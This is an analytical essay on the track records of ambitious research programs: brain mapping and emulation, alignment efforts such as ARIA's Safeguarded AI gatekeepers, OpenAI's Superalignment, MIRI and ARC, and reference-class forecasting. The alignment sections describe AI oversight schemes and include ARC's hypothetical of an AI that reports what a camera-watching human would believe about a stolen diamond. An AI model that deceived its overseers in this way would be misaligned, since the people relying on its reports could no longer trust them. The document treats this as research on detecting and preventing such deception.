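Whole-brain emulation, like provable safety, combines tasks with very different track records. Researchers have to map a brain's wiring, record its activity, and work out how its neurons behave and change. They have become very good at mapping small brains and are getting better at recording, but they still know little about the rules for learning. A funder who judged emulation by the latest maps of fly brains would therefore be far too optimistic.

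### Why a map doesn't run

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

Suppose neurons A and B connect to neuron C, which fires when its total input reaches 10. If each connection adds 6, C fires only when A and B fire together. If each adds 12, either one is enough. If A adds 12 and B subtracts 6, C fires only when A fires and B doesn't. C responds differently in each case, even though the wiring is identical. Electron microscope images offer some clues to these numbers, but Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the images reveal very little about the molecules that determine a connection's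 strength.

Recordings from living animals can help supply the missing numbers, but no one has recorded every spike (the electrical pulse a neuron sends) from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best optical methods measure about a million neurons in a mouse roughly 20 times a second, or about 20 million readings a second. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, recording a whole mouse brain properly would take 14 billion readings a second.

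Even in *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, wiring does not fully predict how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals that travel outside their direct connections.

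### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project began in 2013 with €1 billion in promised funding, much of it from the European Union. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of individual cells within a decade. At the time, the only animal with a complete connectome was the roundworm C. elegans.

Many neuroscientists thought this was far-fetched. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist outside the project, said in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* that the project might not have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". DARPA won funding for its 1980s AI program in much the same way.

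In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter to the European Commission complaining that the project was badly managed and had partly gone off course. An independent committee then told the project to define its goals more clearly and bring cognitive neuroscience back. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger group.

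After that, the project focused more on shared tools, which it eventually combined into an online platform called EBRAINS. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. It had not simulated a whole human brain, but it had produced detailed three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions and started a trial with 356 patients to test whether personalized brain models can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures.

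Thomas Skordas, a senior Commission official, defended the project by recalling that in 2013 hardly anyone believed supercomputers could help simulate the brain. Yves Frégnac, a project member, was less impressed and said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." In March 2023 the Commission rejected a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, though it later invited the team to reapply.

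Both men have a point, since the project's official aims included tools and infrastructure from the start. But Markram's simulation was the goal that made the project a moonshot, and the project didn't achieve it. The American BRAIN Initiative, which promised mainly tools, scores much better, even though the two programs' most useful results are fairly similar.

The missing €393 million probably made little difference to the simulation, because even with the full budget the project would have had no map of a mouse brain to work from, let alone a human one. Researchers are still pursuing similar goals. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and raises doubts about whether the plan is feasible or would be useful.

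### From 300 neurons to 166,000

The first connectome, that of a worm, took 15 years. The researchers' computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons on printed images with colored pens. They also had to combine images from several worms.

| Year | Map | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 |
| 2024 | Brain of an adult female fruit fly | 139,255 |
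| 2025 | One cubic millimeter of mouse cortex | About 120,000, few of them proofread |
| 2026 | Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | 166,691 |

The 2024 figure comes from FlyWire, a collaboration of scientists and proofreaders who had worked on the female fly's brain since 2019. The count for the male fly comes from a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025). When the final version appeared in September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called its connectome the largest brain map to date.

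The male fly connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched, and Schons reports that proofreading one can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, proofreading the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million person-years.

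Schons puts the cost of proofreading at about $1,000 per mouse neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, gave a lower estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. It put the cost of imaging at $200 million to $300 million and estimated that the work could take up to 17 years.

Three newer techniques could change this:

- **Expansion microscopy** swells the tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in diapers, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections.
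- **Protein barcodes** give each neuron its own combination of colors, which makes it easier to follow through the tissue.
- **PATHFINDER**, an AI tool from Google, checks whether a traced neuron has a realistic shape and reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

Schons now believes researchers could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. This is probably optimistic, because it depends on people doing almost no proofreading. Even an 80-fold reduction in the cost of proofreading, from $1,000 to $12.50 per neuron, would leave a total of about $875 million. But expecting a mouse connectome within a couple of decades is no longer absurd.

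### Is this another genome project?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. This 165-fold drop took just under 40 years, so the cost halved about every five years. The cost of DNA sequencing halved every two to three years during the Human Genome Project.

Schons calculates that a whole connectome would cost about $1 billion if the price per neuron fell to $10 for a mouse or 1 cent for a human. If the price starts at $1,000 per neuron for both, the time needed to reach those targets depends heavily on how quickly it falls.

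| Connectome | Fall needed | Halving every 5 years | Halving every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 100-fold | 33 years | 17 years |
| Human | 100,000-fold | 83 years | 42 years |

Mapping the mouse connectome looks quite like the genome project. By 1990, laboratories had sequenced less than 0.2% of the human genome, and the mapped cubic millimeter of mouse cortex is about 0.2% of a mouse brain. Managers can count finished neurons as they once counted finished bases. They can also divide the work among many centers, and partial maps are useful.

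The comparison with DNA sequencing is seriously flawed because neurons become harder to trace in larger brains, while a DNA base is as easy to read in a human as in a worm. The fall in cost from $16,500 to $100 involved only small animals, so it makes mapping mammal brains look closer than it is.

Schons guesses that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, simply by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a much lower estimate of about $4 billion for the scanning equipment. It assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing microscope system with the resolution of another, then run 16,000 of the new microscopes for a year. Neither estimate is very reliable, but they show how much the price depends on tools that don't exist yet.

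### Worms and flies in software

Modelers have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that its simulated nervous system gets no feedback from the body. A newer model, BAAIWorm, responds to simple sensory signals and moves in a realistic zigzag, but it can't learn. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best network could predict the worms' brain activity about 20 seconds ahead.

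Schons argues that critics read too much into the failure to model the worm, because the worm's neural activity is unusually hard to record. Its head swings quickly and its body twists into loops, so researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. This is a good defense of the modelers, but it should still worry a funder. Few people in 1986 would have predicted that the worm's movement would hold up the field for decades, and larger animals may also present unexpected problems.

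Simulations of the fruit fly have gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain directly from its connectome, using very simple neurons that add up their inputs, gradually leak charge and fire at a threshold. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced part of the grooming circuit. So wiring alone carries a lot of information about behavior, at least for simple reflexes. But most of the model's neurons were silent during these tests, and the model couldn't fly, court a mate or learn.

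In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking toward food, stopping to clean off imaginary dust, and eating. In a post quoted by Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said the emulated brain's own circuits were driving the behavior. The company hopes to emulate a mouse next and eventually a human.

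Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how that activity spreads.
3. A few of the neurons that carry commands to the body set its speed and direction, or start grooming or feeding.
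4. Separate software moves the legs, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon's engineers used a few of them and set by hand how strongly each would affect the body. They had already trained the leg software to imitate walking flies. The visual signals currently have little effect on what the simulated fly does. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

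Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested how much a walking virtual fly proves. Her team used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to connect a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might also make the fly walk. Shiu conceded that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

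The criticism is strongest for walking, because the trained leg software produces most of that movement. It is weaker for feeding and grooming, because the brain model had already reproduced parts of both circuits in 2024, without a body. Eon could settle much of the argument by randomly shuffling the connectome and checking whether the fly still feeds and grooms at the right times.

For human-scale simulations, computing power has advanced much faster than data about the brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. At the speed Schons reports, simulating five minutes of brain activity would have taken about ten hours. The simulation came only about a year after Markram's deadline, but the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the connections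 it should have had.

### The missing rules for learning

Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, connections between them strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new connections form over days and weeks. Researchers understand the fastest of these processes fairly well. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that most existing models leave out the slower ones and keep every connection at a fixed strength. An emulation built this way might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory.

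These slow changes are very hard to measure. The microscopes that can show individual connections across a whole brain work only on dead tissue, so researchers can't watch a connection change. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and examine the results. The essay estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed.

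Small errors in these rules could make an emulation resemble someone on a drug, with a changed personality. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory, and common antidepressants alter how people process emotions. This possibility weakens the main alignment argument for emulation, that a copied human would already have human values. The emulation might have them at first and then drift away from them as it learned.

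Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. They expect maps of mammal brains to become feasible long before anyone can record every neuron in one, so modelers will have to infer the behavior of many neurons from their structure. They recommend starting with worms, fish and flies, collecting the wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals, and moving to mammals once researchers have learned which details matter.

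One team recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva during behavioral tests, then scanned the same animal's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

### Will emulation arrive in time?

Schons optimistically forecasts that an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons could arrive within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons admits that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The first human emulations would be generic brains based on data from many people, not copies of particular individuals. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for the field, gave a median date of 2064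 in an older forecast, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that these dates are far too late to help with AI safety. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. AGI could then speed up emulation, but finding the rules would still take 3 to 12 months, because neurons for experiments need 1 to 3 months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and so would scanning a human brain, for a total of 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong.

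The finished emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips, would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and could run at most about five times as fast as a person. At that speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's argument would allow only 20 years of safety research per emulation instead of 4,000. AI systems could also do most of the work far more cheaply.

The author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million. That figure is the product of several guesses, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The argument about timing is much stronger, since it depends only on AI continuing to improve faster than neuroscience.

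Short timelines don't make emulation any easier, but Foresight Institute reports that some people want to speed it up because AGI may come soon. David Dalrymple, a leading advocate of guaranteed safe AI, has presented a plan for a fast "uploading moonshot", and *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* debates that plan.

Their best reply is that the forecasts assume a tiny field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Even the critical essay accepts that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as companies now do on AI, would bring the dates forward considerably. If governments also agreed to pause AI development, emulation might have time to catch up. This plan is coherent, but it succeeds only if the pause happens, the enormous funding arrives and the science then works, so its chance of success is the product of those three probabilities.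 Schons also doubts that even AI will speed up the work dramatically, because it involves dozens of sequential steps, many of them limited by chemistry.

Schons began studying emulation mainly for AI safety but is now less sure that it would help, and instead emphasizes that it could improve understanding of the brain and reduce experiments on living subjects. Brain mapping may be easier to justify on safety grounds than emulation. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agrees with the post but makes an exception for connectomes, and is enthusiastic about certain mapping projects as a way to reduce risks from AI.

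### Scoring mapping and emulation

Brain mapping has a good record. Researchers set out to map the neural wiring of a worm and then a fly, and succeeded at both. The work was slow, but costs have fallen far and other scientists use the maps constantly. A US government program now aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. A mouse connectome is a reasonable bet if funding is steady, which the BRAIN Initiative's has not been lately. A human one this century is possible but much less certain.

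No attempt at whole-brain emulation has succeeded yet. The Human Brain Project missed its founder's goal by a wide margin, and the worm and fly models reproduce only a few behaviors. This record suggests that a human emulation is very unlikely to arrive before highly capable AI. It doesn't show that emulation is impossible, because only a handful of teams have made serious attempts, mostly with too little data.

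A funder who still wants to try could start by paying for the emulation of a small animal. Schons thinks about $100 million would be enough to attempt an insect or a young fish. On the three-to-eight-year forecast, that emulation should exist by about 2034. If by then researchers still can't produce a virtual fly that learns, forecasters will need to push back their dates for human emulation too.

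## The record of alignment's own ambitious programs

The closest precedents for a new alignment moonshot are the large programs that alignment researchers have already tried. A funder should choose among them by what they announced at launch, to avoid favoring the ones that turned out well. Five stand out: a British program on provable safety, a team at OpenAI, the work of two theory institutes, and the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. None has reached its original goal, though for very different reasons, and three are still going in some form.

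### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced its Safeguarded AI program on April 11, 2024, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). The budget was £59 million over four years. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), program director David Dalrymple said he wanted AI to have the kind of safety assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

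In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world effects of another AI's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. Mathematical proofs would back the gatekeeper's judgments. He planned three demonstrations, each meant to answer a common objection.

| Planned demonstration | Objection | What ARIA has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and safety specifications for real systems, such as power grids | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded it |
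| In simulation, a trained AI controller can meet such a specification and still outperform uncertified ones | Provably safe AI wouldn't be competitive | Canceled it |
| An organization will use such a system in its real operations | Nobody would adopt it | Moved the focus to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple thought that any one of these would make the program worthwhile, and that all three together would reveal a path to safe transformative AI. He hoped the program would end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

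Dalrymple also hoped that success would persuade the world to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, and he illustrated this with a simple game-theory model. If people believe that making the world safe this way would take 30 years, and that gatekept AI would meanwhile deliver only 3% of the value of unrestricted AI, nobody has a reason to agree to the restriction. A successful program might change those beliefs to 13 years and 6%. In the model, each side would then want to cooperate as long as the others did. The numbers were illustrative, but they show how much the plan depended on changing people's beliefs quickly.

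ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single nonprofit to do the machine-learning work. It offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues shortly before applications closed that they would probably choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

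Nora Ammann has since become director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, gives two reasons for the changes. AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modeling and proof. (Dalrymple had explained that many of the abilities the nonprofit was meant to develop would probably arrive soon anyway.) Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead.

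ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for uses in physical systems such as power grids. It says the plan was based partly on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress had disproved. People can use an openly available model without a gatekeeper, and a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from those who do.

The program is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It will end in late 2027. Ammann defines narrow success as a working toolkit and credible demonstrations on important systems.

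### Good management or a lost goal?

Dalrymple presents the change of course as good management, and later events support him. In 2026 general-purpose AI systems wrote proofs about existing software on a very large scale, without a specialized £18 million program to train them. ARIA stopped before paying for the main machine-learning effort and kept the part of the program that becomes more useful as AI improves. Japan's Fifth Generation project, by contrast, spent a decade on special hardware while ordinary computers caught up.

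But the new focus is on software verification, which already has the best record of any part of the problem. Eight successful cybersecurity projects would show that AI can extend that record to more software. A funder would learn much less from them about whether anyone can guarantee how a general-purpose AI system will affect the world. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the program has little more than a year left.

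Both views can be right. The change probably increased the expected benefit of the remaining money but reduced the chance of reaching the original goal. A funder estimating how often moonshots succeed should count the second effect, even if they would have made the same decision as ARIA.

### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would try to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems.

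To make sure the first automated researcher was aligned, the team would use AI to help evaluate work that people found hard to judge, and would search automatically for bad behavior and suspicious activity inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so, which is a clearer test than most research programs set themselves.

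OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after less than 11 months. A half-dozen sources told him that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more.

One source said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% or 5% each year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, giving the team 20% of the 2023 amount in each of the four years would have used about 5% of the company's total over the period. Giving it 5% of the 2023 amount each year would have used 1.3%. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem as a whole and expected other teams to contribute, so some of it could have gone to those teams.

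Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. According to Kahn's sources, his absence left the team without anyone influential enough to win it resources, although one source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. OpenAI didn't comment, and the sources were anonymous, but most of them backed up Leike's public account.

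Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said they would keep improving safety work. They emphasized rigorous testing and learning from experience with real models. Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left by August, along with cofounder John Schulman.

The team published research on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but its larger plan never got a proper trial, so the team's end is poor evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher would work. It is much better evidence that a company's public pledge doesn't guarantee funding, particularly when the pledge sets no yearly amounts and depends on one executive's standing.

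### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has been unusually frank about its results. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, according to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

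From 2013, MIRI's main research was a mathematical program called Agent Foundations, which studies how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and pursue goals. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015) describes the program's targets as the technical problems people must solve before they can build smarter-than-human AI that is reliably aligned with human interests. MIRI set no date for solving them.

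Infra-Bayesianism, a later theory, is an example of this work. In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner divides its confidence among a list of hypotheses and adjusts it as evidence comes in. This can go badly if the truth isn't on the list, and no AI system could list every way the world might be. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to describe good reasoning in that situation. The problem is closely related to the weak point of provable safety, which is that a proof can be based on a wrong model of the world.

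In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a second program, aimed at finding new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't easily find out either, because MIRI kept most of the results private.

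Soares also argued that alignment researchers are working to a deadline, so it can be right to abandon a project that is going too slowly, even if it might succeed eventually. This argument applies to any alignment moonshot. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away.

By then MIRI was turning to policy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organization had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. The Agent Foundations team left that June. Money doesn't seem to have been the main reason. MIRI (2025) reports that it spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and didn't need to hold a fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025. It still funds a small amount of technical research.

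Some supporters thought MIRI had given up too much. One staff member dissented in Bourgon's update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody does the research in the meantime. Someone on MIRI's side replied that its leaders no longer had enough hope in Agent Foundations to support it, though the writer was glad the work existed. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the split, but came to think the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in them. A network set up to support several of them then raised little money.

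That result weakens the argument that a program can move elsewhere when its sponsor changes direction. The people and ideas survive, but the people may no longer have the resources for a serious attempt.

### Two programs with no finish date

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its first major report set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. Researchers want the AI to say that the diamond is gone. But if they train it on cases that people can judge from the camera, it might learn to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe, because both behaviors would get the same score in training.

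ARC's researchers would propose a training method, then look for any imaginable case in which it would fail. In early 2022 they ran a public contest and gave prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals, but none solved the problem. They have since tried to develop a looser kind of proof that would estimate how a network behaves from its structure and could be revised if someone noticed something new. Christiano left for a US government post in 2024, and ARC continues without him. It has not solved the problem or shown that it can't be solved.

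Other researchers have tried to understand neural networks by working out the method a network has learned, much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a compiled program. The most ambitious version of this work would explain everything the network does, and so would reveal any hidden dangerous goal.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading ones, reported disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can hope to interpret. A much simpler method was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In December the team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic" work, which it would judge by whether it helped with specific safety problems in current models.

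Work on complete explanations continues elsewhere, but still on a very small scale. In January 2026 ARC published a collection of tiny networks as a challenge. The largest its researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 as well, but failed. Leading AI models have many billions. Partial understanding can still be useful, as DeepMind's team argues, but it couldn't rule out a hidden goal in the unexplained part.

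### Why they ended and how to count them

| Program | State in late 2026 | Main cause of any ending or change |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Running until the end of 2027 with different aims | AI progress overtook one part; ARIA chose to change the rest |
| Superalignment | Ended in 2024 | Organizational collapse |
| MIRI's mathematical research | Mostly ended at MIRI | Technical failure, then a deliberate move to policy |
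| ARC's theory research | Running | None |
| Full reverse-engineering | Running, without DeepMind's team | Disappointing results |

What a funder should learn from each program depends on why it ended. A technical failure should lower the funder's estimate that similar methods will work. An organizational collapse is weak evidence about the method, but it should lower the estimate that the next team will keep its funding long enough to test it. When AI progress overtakes a program, the original task may become easier for somebody else, as writing proofs did.

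A deliberate change of aim is harder to interpret, because it depends on the leaders' judgment of the alternatives. ARIA and MIRI both cited rapid AI progress but moved in nearly opposite directions. ARIA put less hope in international agreement and more in technical tools, while MIRI did the reverse. ARIA had in mind a system of gatekeepers and MIRI a halt to development, but even so, the two changes can't both be evidence that technical work was the wrong bet.

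A program that drops its stated goal counts as not having reached it, as with the Human Brain Project. Programs still pursuing their goals should count as undecided. Calling them failures would be like calling the Human Genome Project a failure in early 1999, when most of the sequence was still missing.

Leaving out undecided programs also causes a bias, because failures often come sooner than successes. Suppose ten programs start in the same year. Eight fail within five years, and the other two succeed in the fifteenth. In the sixth year, a funder who counts only finished programs will find no successes among eight, although the final success rate will be 20%. The opposite mistake is to let a program stay undecided forever, in which case fusion research could never count as a failure.

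Of the five alignment programs, Superalignment and MIRI's research ended without reaching their goals. Safeguarded AI has given up on a timely agreement about gatekeepers, but it could still show that AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. If a funder counts Safeguarded AI as undecided, along with ARC's research and full reverse-engineering, the record is no successes in two decided cases and three cases undecided.

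The fairest solution is to score every program as of a date chosen in advance. OpenAI's four-year deadline would have fallen in July 2027, and Safeguarded AI ends in December 2027. ARC and the researchers trying to reverse-engineer networks completely never set a deadline, so the funder has to choose one. The natural choice is the date by which the funder expects the safety method to be needed.

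## From a reference class to a probability

Neither of the two alignment programs that have ended reached its goal, but two cases are far too few to give a funder a probability. A larger class of past programs would provide more cases, but one proposal belongs to many classes, and their success rates differ enormously. Suppose a team asks for ten years of government money to work on provable safety. Its proposal is both a formal verification project, like CompCert and seL4, which succeeded, and a large public AI program, like Strategic Computing, which mostly failed. If the team compares itself with the programs DARPA started in 1991, it can claim a 67% chance of success if success means producing something useful, or about 3% if it means producing something as important as the internet.

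Philosophers call this the reference class problem. People usually see it as a difficulty for the view that a probability is the share of cases in a class. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that rival views, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. So a funder can't avoid the problem by calling its probability a judgment.

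*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* illustrates how much the choice of reference class can matter. It describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts were asked whether a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. To help them, the organizers sorted 35 American innovations into five classes and calculated how often the government had led the project. The share was 23% for past AI developments, 40% for general-purpose technologies, 57% for technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% for ambitious science and engineering projects, and 78% for megaprojects. A statistical tool that weighted the classes equally gave 59%, with a 90% range of 21% to 88%. The participants' average forecast was 34%, almost the same as before they saw the data. These are rates of government leadership, not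 of success, but success rates also depend on the choice of class.

No rule determines which reference class is right. Narrower classes resemble the proposal more closely but contain fewer cases. The best a funder can do is use several classes and give more weight to the more relevant ones.

### The failures nobody remembers

Any reference class assembled from memory will also suffer from survivorship bias. Suppose governments launch 100 ambitious programs and 10 reach their goals. People remember all 10 successes and 5 notorious failures, but forget the other 85 programs. A list made from memory will then show 10 successes among 15 programs, a rate of 67%, when the true rate is 10%. Studying those 15 more carefully won't correct the estimate, because the other 85 are missing from the list.

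The size of the error depends on how many failures people forget. If they remembered 30 of the 90, the apparent rate would be 25%. A funder who knew that people remember only one failure in 18 could count each remembered failure 18 times and recover the true 10%, but nobody knows that fraction.

It is safer to start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. Budget lines are a good source because officials write them before they know which programs will fail. The Potomac Institute's count of DARPA's 1991 programs used them. Calls for proposals also work because the funder announces the winners at the start, as with the Gates Foundation's 43 original grants.

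To build a larger list, a researcher could take several old budgets, copy out every program that meets a written test of ambition, record its stated goal, and only then look up what happened. This takes a lot of work because budget lines often describe goals vaguely, and agencies rename and merge programs. The list would also omit unfunded proposals, but that suits a funder who wants the odds for a program it will fund.

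### Davidson's four classes

Nobody seems to have made such a list for moonshots in general. The most developed substitute is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving that estimates the chance that someone will build AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort researchers have put in and that they haven't succeeded. Because the method uses so little information about AI, a funder can apply it to other ambitious programs.

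Davidson treats each year of sustained research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The most important input is the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year. He sets it using four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
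| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other major technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

His preferred range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, and his best single guess is about 1/300. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

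The class with the most weight also has a serious gap in its evidence. In a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson admits that he should ideally have gathered success rates for research fields with ambitious goals, but he lists achievements such as the atomic bomb, antibiotics and the Moon landing, which took 78 years on average. He picked them because they succeeded. To allow for this, he divides his cautious estimate by three, which is a guess. In the invented population of 100 programs, the apparent success rate was almost seven times too high.

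The class of technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 avoids this bias, because nobody knew then which ones would work. Davidson supposes there were ten and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, so their average chance is below 5%. That is also only a guess, but anyone who wrote down the ten technologies in 2020 can check it in 2030.

### From one year to ten

Davidson's formula extends Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its record so far, after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For a project that hasn't started, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is far too high for something as hard as AGI.

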